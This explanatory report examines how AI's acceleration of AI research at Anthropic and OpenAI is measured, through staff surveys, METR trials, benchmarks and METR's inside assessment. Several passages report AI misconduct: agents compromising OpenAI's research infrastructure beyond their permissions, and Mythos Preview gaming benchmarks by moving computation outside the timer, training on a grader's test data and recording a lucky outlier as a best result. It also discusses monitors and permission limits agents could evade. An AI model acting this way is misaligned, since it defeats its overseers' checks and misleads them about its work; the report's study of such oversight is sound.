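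OpenAI has also reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, though the company's compute had grown significantly too. Researchers were posting fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical support. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the traffic, and one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. A count of support requests doesn't measure how fast research is moving, but it is hard to inflate by running more agents.

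### Choosing the next step

Most of these counts measure execution. The closest thing to a published measure of judgement is Anthropic's comparison of 129 research detours, in which the best model's win rate against the researcher rose from 51% to 64% in five months. The detours all came from sessions between January and March 2026 in which researchers worked on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing.

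With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly eight points. The models probably improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The judge also had unequal evidence, because the researcher's choice was known to have led to a detour, while nobody had tried the model's suggestion. A suggestion that sounded good but would have failed could therefore still win.

The models did far worse at moments where the researcher had chosen well. If the best model wins 64% of the time at detours and 20% elsewhere, it beats researchers overall only if more than two thirds of their decisions are detours, which seems unlikely for skilled staff.

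A more representative test would pick a random sample of decisions and carry out both suggestions for each. This would be expensive for large experiments, but a company could do it for small ones. The company could also record each suggestion before anyone knew the outcome, so that the judge couldn't favour whichever idea looked better in hindsight.

### How researchers spend their time

Chan and colleagues recommend that companies wanting to know how automation affects oversight start with the three records they consider most feasible: how researchers spend their time, what part AI plays in high-stakes decisions, and what AI systems are permitted to do. Companies rarely publish any of these, though the November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has a section on where researchers allocate their time.

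Records of how researchers spend their time would show which tasks still need people. If coding fell from half of their hours to a tenth, they might spend the freed time choosing experiments, checking agents' work or waiting for chips. A count of AI-written code would be about the same in each case, though the consequences would be very different.

The records would also show how closely people review AI's work. Suppose an engineer used to spend five hours a week reading 2,000 lines of other people's code, which is nine seconds per line. If agents produce eight times as much code and she still has five hours, she has about one second per line. At 40 times as much, she has less than a quarter of a second, so she must be approving most of it unread or relying on an automated reviewer, even if the company's rules require a human reviewer for every change.

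Chan and colleagues suggest that outside groups develop time-tracking software for this purpose. Software can record which program is open but not what someone is thinking about. If a researcher supervises four agents during an hour-long meeting, it is unclear whether that hour counts as supervision, communication or both. Asking staff short questions at random times would handle this better, although they may dislike the interruptions and describe their work as more careful than it was.

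### AI's part in major decisions

A large developer probably makes few enough decisions about big training runs, releases and how to divide compute that it could record them all. For each, it could note who proposed it, who wrote the analysis, what AI recommended and whether a person changed the recommendation. These records would show whether people still direct the research, which is very hard to infer from code or tokens.

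The form could record a decision as human just because a human signed it. If AI recommends a course of action in 40 cases and managers accept 39 unchanged, the recommendations may be excellent, or the managers may have stopped checking them. Knowing how long managers spent on each case, and whether they had any analysis that did not come from AI, would help distinguish the two. A company could also occasionally insert a recommendation with a known flaw and see whether anyone rejects it, as airports do with fake weapons in baggage scans.

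AI can also shape a decision without recommending anything. An agent that chooses which of 500 experiments to describe in a two-page summary narrows the options managers consider, yet the managers may sincerely report that they made the decision themselves. A useful record would therefore cover the preparation for the final meeting as well as the meeting itself.

Such records could expose a company's plans. Partly for this reason, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments build systems for reporting them confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect individual companies but could hide a single developer that had handed its largest decisions to AI.

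### What AI may do without approval

A permission list states which actions AI systems may take on their own. It might allow an agent to read the codebase and start experiments on up to 64 chips, but require a person's approval to merge code, use more chips or change the monitoring software. Companies need access controls anyway, so they should already have much of this information. Dated copies would show when a developer gave its agents more authority. An increase in the experiment limit from 64 chips to 10,000 in six months would be a major change even if the share of code written by AI stayed the same.

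Practice can be stricter than the list, because staff may not give their agents all the freedom the list allows, but it can also be much looser. An engineer who receives 200 requests for approval a day may accept them all without reading them. An agent limited to 64 chips per experiment could start 100 experiments at once. An agent that works under an employee's account may have all of that employee's permissions.

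Agents can also go beyond what anyone has allowed. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, which an outsider could not have foreseen from a permission list. OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and restored it with significant additional restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

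Comparing the list with logs of what agents did would catch more of these differences. Anthropic has published some relevant totals for August 2026. PyTorchKR reports that about 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform alone, and that monitoring covered all of the agents' actions. According to IT之家, the system that checks actions in advance blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection, of which about 50 reached a person.

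The rate of blocked actions could be low because the agents rarely attempt anything dangerous or because the monitor misses most of their dangerous attempts. PyTorchKR suggests that Anthropic publish how often its monitors detect known kinds of misbehaviour and let independent testers try to get past them. A government could also ask for a random sample of transcripts that the monitors did not flag, and have people check whether the agents stayed within their written permissions.

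## Staff surveys, controlled trials and benchmark tests

Logs of what AI agents did don't show how much they speed up people's work. The cheapest way to find out is to ask the staff. Timing the same kind of work with and without AI is more reliable, but METR, which ran the best-known trial of this sort, now struggles to find developers willing to work without AI.

### What Anthropic's staff report

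In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without any AI models. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work that people take on only because AI makes it easy.

In an earlier survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6, the median answer was about twofold, and answers ranged from 1.3 to eight times. The twelvefold figure that Cotra cites is more recent. Some of the rise from two to four to twelve could come from a change in who answered or how they understood the question, because the first figure came from that survey, the second from a Slack poll and the third from informal reports.

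Anthropic first published the fourfold figure in April, in the system card for Mythos Preview (the technical document that accompanies a model), and described the method only later. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* complained that "productivity uplift" could mean several things:

| Meaning | What the respondent has to estimate |
|---|---|
| Faster staff | How many times faster everyone would have to work without AI to be as productive as they are now |
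| More staff | How many times larger the company would have to be without AI |
| Same tasks | How many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI |

A fourfold answer to the question in the first row indicates a larger gain than the same answer to the others, because extra people add less than extra speed and last week's work may include tasks that nobody would have done by hand. The post's author thinks Anthropic employees who have considered the first question in detail would answer closer to 1.5 than to four.

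Researchers disagree just as much about how to convert uplift into a pace of progress. In the system card, Anthropic estimated that uplift would have to be roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold, to double the company's overall pace of progress. Redwood Research estimates that about 5.3-fold would be enough, and understands the AI Futures Project's model to imply about eightfold. By Redwood Research's calculation, a true fourfold uplift would make progress 1.75 times as fast. Depending on the conversion used, the same poll result could therefore put Anthropic far below its threshold of a twofold speedup or fairly close to it. Kwa could not check Anthropic's estimate because its method is not public.

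Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat below fourfold. Its staff had overrated the model before. In the first weeks of internal use, several people claimed that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up and found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or of a different kind. For some apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic looked mainly at positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

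### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked them separately about speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value, meaning how much more useful their work had become to them, their team or their managers. The median answer was 3 times for speed but 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on how METR phrased the question.

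In METR's example of how the two can differ, an academic spends a tenth of the week building a small website with AI, which would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and works at the usual pace for the rest. The week's work would have taken 3.9 times as long without AI, yet the website may add very little to the research. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think about speed this way, although the March poll should have reduced the problem by asking only about projects they would have done anyway.

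The wording affected even the answers about value. One question was about how long last month's work would have taken without AI if it had to deliver equal value. Another was about what fraction of that value the person could have delivered without AI. Someone who answers "twice as long" to the first should answer "half" to the second, but the two sets of answers were noticeably inconsistent.

METR recruited people from GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own networks, and only about 2% of those it emailed responded. People with strong views about AI may have been more willing to take part. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR's earlier finding that people overestimate AI's help may have made them more realistic, or they may have given that finding too much weight.

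METR also examined seven respondents who had reported a gain in value of tenfold or more in at least two answers. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Such checks would be much easier inside a frontier developer, where an investigator could compare a person's answers with the experiments they had finished.

### The trial of early-2025 tools

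METR had reason to distrust self-reports because it had tested them in a randomised controlled trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks between February and June 2025. They maintained large open-source projects, averaging over a million lines of code, and had worked on them for an average of about five years.

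Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, then forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long they had worked, including time spent on changes requested by reviewers. METR paid them $150 an hour. Because the developers chose the tasks before the random draw, AI could not affect which tasks they picked or how they divided up the work.

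| Source | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain. It is more striking that the developers still thought AI had saved them time after finishing the work.

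The slowdown may have been specific to the setting. The developers knew their code very well, the projects had high standards, and fewer than half of the participants had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations, found evidence for five and against six, and could not settle the other ten. They warned against concluding that AI is useless in other settings or that later models would not help in this one. The trial measured tools that AI companies have long since replaced.

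### Why METR changed the experiment

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By February 2026 it had data on more than 800 tasks but considered the results an unreliable guide to the effect of current tools (METR 2026).

| Developers | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| From the first trial (10) | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
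| Newly recruited (47) | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone establishes a speed-up. METR still believes AI had begun to help, and that the true effect was probably larger than the measured one. More developers were refusing to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Among participants, 30–50% said they had left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI.

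Suppose a developer has five tasks that take 20 hours each by hand and two hours with AI, and five that take two hours either way. AI cuts her total from 110 hours to 20. If she submits only the second five to the trial, it measures no speed-up. METR thinks such choices affected only a minority of developers and tasks, so the real bias would be smaller than in this example. But the trial probably lacked the keenest users of AI, who most resemble the staff of a frontier AI company.

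METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruiting harder. Some participants were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. The time spent on a task also became hard to measure, because a developer could start an agent on one task and work on another while waiting.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, and trials in which it chooses the tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI on every task or on none. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer keen AI users would volunteer.

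Unlike METR, a frontier developer could give a new internal model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the others. No one would have to work without AI. But the comparison would measure only the gain over the previous model, and a few weeks may be too short for any effect on research results to appear.

### What surveys can tell a government

The developers in the first trial believed AI had made them about 1.25 times as fast, but it had actually made them about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of roughly 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's fourfold figure by 1.5 gives about 2.7, which happens to be close to Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 for coding agents alone.

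However, a government should not use 1.5 as a standard correction. METR knows of no other study that collected both self-reports and experimental results from the same people on the same measure, so the correction would rest on 16 developers and outdated tools. Anthropic's staff have far more practice with AI, which may make them better judges, but they also run many agents at once, which may make it harder to imagine how they would have done the work alone.

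Self-reports are still useful when the reported gain is very large. In the trial, a believed gain of 20% was consistent with an actual loss, so a government should give little weight to a survey that finds a small speed-up. An error of the same size could not turn a fourfold gain into a loss, but it could easily put a company on the wrong side of a threshold, especially since the conversions from uplift to progress differ so much.

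Repeated surveys could be more informative than a single one. If people always overestimate by the same factor, the error cancels out when a government compares one year with the next. This requires the same wording and, ideally, the same respondents. METR hopes to repeat its survey in this way. Asking people to remember past gains is a poor substitute. The median respondent to METR's survey estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, but respondents gave both estimates in the same sitting, so the 2025 figure relied on memory.

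Research groups also disagree about who should answer. METR recommends asking managers or staff who study productivity, since they may judge the gains more objectively than the people using the tools. Redwood Research prefers employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and have thought about forecasting, even if they are not a representative sample. A government could require both a survey of a random sample of researchers, to show how widely AI helps, and longer interviews with a few well-informed people, to estimate how much it helps.

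Respondents may also have a stake in the result. Employees who own shares may want the company's models to look powerful, but they have a reason to give low answers if high ones would bring extra safety obligations.

### METR's review of Anthropic's survey

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on one survey of 16 employees to argue that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic turned to the survey because the model had already reached the top of most of the company's automated tests. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

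In May 2026 METR published two versions of its assessment, one of the report as it stood and one that allowed for corrections Anthropic was expected to make. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) finds that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that the survey was too weak to rule out dangerous capabilities.

The lowest answer employees could choose for the key question was "unlikely," defined as below 50%. Sixteen people who all thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answers as 16 who all thought it was 49%, and a 49% chance is hard to reconcile with a very low risk.

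Five employees had first chosen a higher probability. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with people who might have underrated the model. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly answered the question, yet the original report stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that this counted a missing answer as a negative one.

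The wording may have pushed answers in the same direction. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model required a higher safety level. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered the framing, the follow-ups and the small sample each a minor problem on its own. It was more concerned that the answer options were coarse and that people may not be able to judge AI's effect on their work.

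METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Without this outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. A government may not have evidence from months of public use, because a developer can use a model for research long before releasing it, or without ever releasing it.

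METR recommended surveying more staff, using neutral wording, and either adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting staff enter any percentage. It also suggested tracking research spending and algorithmic efficiency, which don't depend on anyone's opinion of the model. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, and it made no redactions.

Anthropic's survey about Mythos Preview, published in April, was hardly larger, with 18 participants. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with staff, but this time it did not.

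### Tests of research skill

Benchmarks avoid these problems because they directly measure what a model can do. The benchmarks most relevant to AI research use realistic tasks. METR's RE-Bench compares agents with human experts on open-ended machine learning engineering problems. OpenAI's PaperBench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published AI papers without the original code. Chan and colleagues cite both as part of the evidence that AI is making progress on research tasks, but are unsure how much such results translate into higher productivity.

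Many older tests can no longer distinguish between the best models. In SWE-bench, models must fix real bugs in open-source software, and scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. In CORE-Bench, models are given the code and data behind a paper and must reproduce its results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test 15 months later, according to Anthropic.

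METR intended its time horizon measure to have no fixed maximum. It measures how long people take to complete each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, that the model completes half the time. This differs from how long the model can run, since an agent may need only an hour for a task that takes a person 16 hours. Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours two years later. The doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four.

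The measure still requires tasks long enough to challenge the models. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December 2025 to February 2026, describes even the expanded set as nearly saturated. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least" 16 hours. A 16-hour horizon in April 2026 would reach 64 hours by December if it kept doubling every four months, or about 35 hours at the older rate. Distinguishing between these rates would require many tasks that take a skilled person most of a week or longer, and such tasks are expensive to build and time.

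A 50% success rate is also too low for much research. A company that gives an agent a two-day task needs someone to check whether it failed, which can take hours. The horizon at 80% reliability is considerably shorter. It was 70 minutes for the most advanced model when Chan and colleagues wrote their paper.

Once a model saturates a test, a monitor can no longer use the test to rule out capabilities. Anthropic had used its own tests for this purpose, because a model that failed them could not do things that research probably requires. One task asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast, while Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Three of the tasks have a score that represents 40 hours of human work, and Mythos Preview beat that score on two of them. Anthropic concluded that the tests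 no longer provided evidence that the model was below the threshold.

High scores can also come from cheating. In the training task, Mythos Preview sometimes moved the computation outside the timed part of the program. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded these attempts and had people check the best results, but an outsider who received only the scores would have to trust that Anthropic had caught every case.

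With the tests saturated, Anthropic based its judgement mainly on everyday use. Its responsible scaling officer, who oversees the safety policy, concluded that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers. The system card lists failures that the tests had missed. In one case, after optimising some code, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best. Anthropic admits that it is hard to show outsiders the basis for such a judgement. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated.

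### From test scores to daily use

METR's first trial shows that a model can do well on tests without providing a practical benefit. By Anthropic's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour and a half. The tasks in the trial took two hours on average, so the model should have been able to do many of them, but developers were slower when they had access to it or to similar models.

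Benchmark scores are only a leading indicator of automation, partly because a test defines success in advance. In a real project, someone has to check that the code is correct, fits the rest of the software and is worth keeping. METR has reported that many code changes that pass SWE-bench would not be merged into the project. Companies also have to give agents access to their systems, set permissions and find the compute to run them before using them for this work.

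Tests can also miss progress. One group of outside testers gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. An experienced engineer would have needed between several days and a week to find and implement those four. The testers had too little time to let the model run many experiments, so it might have done better with more time. However, the problem was well defined and gave quick feedback, unlike many research problems.

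In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about proposed tests of coding and debugging that models could not yet pass. Six predicted that AI able to pass the tests could significantly automate research, but the other two objected that real research depends on harder and more open-ended tasks. Five of the eight suggested measuring how much AI helps researchers instead of testing agents on their own.

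A government could keep tests useful for longer by commissioning new ones and keeping the tasks secret, so that developers cannot train on them. It would also need access to developers' internal models, since scores for public models may lag behind those for internal ones. Once a model passes, the government would have to check usage logs and researchers' working hours to see whether the company has handed the work over to it.

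## An outside investigation with access to internal data

Usage logs, staff surveys, accounts and test scores are more informative together, but outsiders rarely get to see them all. METR did so at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. In its assessment, published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also thinks AI causes most of the increase. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers can only partly check the first conclusion and can hardly check the second.

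### Access, payment and redaction

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling its access "unprecedented." The access covered training compute for each area of research, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

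Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* by Chan and Huamani (2026) of the Associated Press. METR is funded by donations and took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

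*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got better access than it had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews. It did not ask to try the unreleased models, and was not given the chance. Midway through the investigation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so outsiders still have only Anthropic's own figures for that split.

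METR controlled its methods and conclusions. It could also tell readers whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on redacted material.

METR had less access in two other projects at Anthropic that autumn. In September, METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions.

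| METR's work | Main evidence | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 evaluation, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, and ten business days of access to the model | Could review and edit METR's draft; METR approved the final text |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto publication or redact any part |
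| Acceleration assessment, November | Eleven weeks of internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information |

These rights were a poor guide to how much METR could publish. Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, although it had a veto, but removed most of the key evidence from the November assessment, over which it had less power. This is probably because the October review discussed a safety argument, while the November assessment drew on research data that a competitor could use.

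The terms were also changing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. By then, only two weeks of the acceleration assessment remained. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, the six team members have company hardware and a place to work, and Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish.

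### How the index becomes a rate of progress

METR's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's index puts models and benchmarks on a single scale. It assumes that a model scores about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability, and that scores rise along an S-shaped curve as capability increases. The capability and difficulty values are those that best fit all the known scores. The index can compare two models that never took the same test if other models' scores link their tests.

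The next step is to plot each model's score against a date. The choice of date matters because a company can change how long it holds a model back. Suppose a developer finishes two models 12 months apart and the second scores 15 points higher. If it releases the first after four months and the second after one, the release dates are only nine months apart, so progress appears to be 20 points a year instead of 15. Anthropic gave METR the dates on which models became available to most of its employees. Brinsa points out that using this kind of date puts a model the company never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

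If progress is steady, the points lie close to a straight line. A steady rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the length of task a model can do, so even a straight line represents rapid progress, and a steeper one means the exponential growth has sped up. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, the recent trend on METR's graph is about 29 points a year. METR estimates that this is 1.9 times the earlier rate, or about 15 points a year before the change. Anthropic's progress in the year from October 2025 would therefore have taken roughly two years at the earlier rate.

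| Basis of the estimate | Current rate ÷ earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval covers only the noise in the data and assumes that METR's way of fitting the lines is right. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from fitting them in other ways. For example, an analyst has to decide which models to include, and there are so few that a single model can change a line's slope. According to Mowshowitz, adding Anthropic's latest unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in one of the company's earlier system cards.

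METR offers two interpretations of the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case the index exaggerates the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The competitors' models would then look more capable than they are, which could distort a scale that includes them, and the estimate of 1.9 might be closer to the truth. Choosing between these interpretations would require knowing how each company prepares its models for tests, and METR had inside access to only one company.

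METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. On a 200-question test, a model that improves from 50% to 67% answers 34 more questions correctly. If scores follow the usual logistic (S-shaped) curve, improving from 98% to 99% represents about the same gain in capability but adds only two correct answers. A couple of faulty questions could therefore shift a strong model's score by the equivalent of several months of progress at the old rate, or hide a real gain of that size.

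Finally, the index measures performance on tasks with clear answers, and METR is uncertain how this performance relates to broader real-world ability. A company that got much better at training models for tasks with clear answers, but no better at anything else, would show the same change in slope.

### Why METR attributes most of it to AI

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If the old pace is 1 and the current pace is 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and without AI Anthropic would still be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. Cotra's estimate of how productive the researchers have become depends on both this attribution and the doubling.

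The 80% applies to the current pace, not to how the acceleration began. METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Both judgements could be right if, for instance, a new training method produced a burst of easy improvements and growing help from AI kept up the pace as those ran out.

Little of the reasoning behind the 80% is public. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative, was not the cause. But more or better researchers could also have contributed. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned hiring, as dprkay notes. One considered it the biggest factor, and the other considered it one of the two biggest. The assessment describes a third researcher's favoured interpretation only as a "redacted non-AI factor."

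Cotra writes that METR's main reasons for crediting AI were redacted. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence. An outsider who accepts the 80% figure is mostly trusting the judgement of people who saw more of the evidence.

METR reports that AI cannot yet produce major advances in the core of model training without human help, though researchers described early hints that this could soon change. METR's finding about current AI is consistent with Anthropic's own ratings for August, in which no type of research work reached the highest level of automation.

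### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra summarises it, the threshold requires that overall capabilities are advancing, or that Anthropic expects them to advance, at twice the earlier rate, and that AI is plausibly the cause.

The condition about the cause requires only "plausibly", so METR's guess of 80% easily meets it, unless the condition is read to mean that AI alone must have doubled the pace.

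The condition about the pace is harder to judge because METR used a different baseline. It compared the current pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If that average was 15 points a year but Anthropic had sustained 18 for part of the period without much help from AI, today's 29 points would be only 1.6 times the relevant rate. But Anthropic's staff began using Claude Code during that period. If AI had already raised the pace in 2025, the rate without it was below 15, and the true ratio is higher than 1.9.

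Anthropic can also meet the pace condition with a forecast. For example, a company that measures a ratio of 1.7 but forecasts 2.3 for its next models has reached the threshold. METR saw forecasts for a future model but could not publish them, so nobody outside can apply this half of the test.

### What the August risk report said in public and in private

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the recent changes to the policy. According to the public version, AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2."

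METR also read a private version, which gave a central estimate just below two, according to Brinsa's account of METR's companion review. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using figures from the private version, METR derived an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

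The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate of 1.97, but it would have been equally consistent with an estimate of 1.2, and the difference between those two estimates is most of what a government would want to know. Anthropic reported only that its estimate was below 2, and left out the admission that it might be wrong. Whether the estimate was above or below 2 was the least reliable part of the finding, because the gap between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure.

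METR's companion review rates the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models as low, even though they may already have crossed the early-warning threshold. These findings are consistent, since a warning threshold should come before the danger. The review's timing is more worrying, because METR published it 113 days after 15 July. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace, its models improved in that time by as much as they once did in more than seven months.

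### Which evidence readers can see

METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table in this section draws on that account and on the outside summaries.

| Published | Seen by METR but redacted | Not obtained or not completed |
|---|---|---|
| AECI scores, including unreleased models under neutral names | Key intermediate measures | Direct use of unreleased models |
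| The 1.9 estimate and alternatives to it | Estimates of algorithmic progress | The check of how compute is split between safety and capabilities |
| Quotations from 11 researchers, with some details missing | Details of possible bottlenecks | Unrestricted access to internal systems |
| The finding that training compute does not explain the acceleration | Forecasts for a future model | |
| The guess that AI causes about 80% of it | The main reasons for that guess | |

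The redactions affect the most useful evidence in the list. Estimates of algorithmic progress would show whether research is producing more improvements for the same compute, without relying on saturated benchmarks. Details of bottlenecks would help show whether the pace can continue. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot see which bottlenecks METR considered.

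METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It also discloses that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator in that position has an incentive to be lenient, even if nobody pays it.

### Those who found the result convincing

Mowshowitz treats the assessment as confirmation of what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months, and was surprised mainly that others had not expected it. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR is therefore less likely to have interpreted the evidence wishfully.

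Mowshowitz also thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. METR did say it found the redacted material most informative, which supports his reading. But METR also wrote that much of the material had several plausible interpretations, so a reader with full access might well end up with a wide range too.

Several forecasters moved their predictions earlier. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, did so dramatically. Mowshowitz thinks the direction is right but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

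Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the assessment strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He considers it only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating without more chips, because a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow it later.

Davidson also argues that if progress has become faster for some reason other than extra labour from AI, the same research effort must be producing more progress than before, perhaps because reinforcement learning opened up easier improvements. That would also make a self-sustaining acceleration somewhat more likely, so people who doubt AI's role can reject this conclusion only by disputing that progress has become faster.

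### Doubts about the index, the baseline and the cause

The best alternative explanation is that Anthropic was late to adopt a method OpenAI already had. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2026) observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the industry's best scores on Epoch AI's public index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering). Nearly all of that change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores did not show a similar change until late 2025, when they also began rising roughly twice as fast.

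OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by a similar factor, about a year apart. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration should have a different cause, when Anthropic could have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did.

METR's finding about compute does not rule this out, because a company can move compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning without its total training compute growing any faster. METR saw compute broken down by area, so it could have looked for such a shift, but the public cannot. METR's concession about late 2025 is also compatible with nostalgebraist's explanation of how the acceleration began. The disagreement is over what sustains the acceleration, and the evidence about that is mostly redacted.

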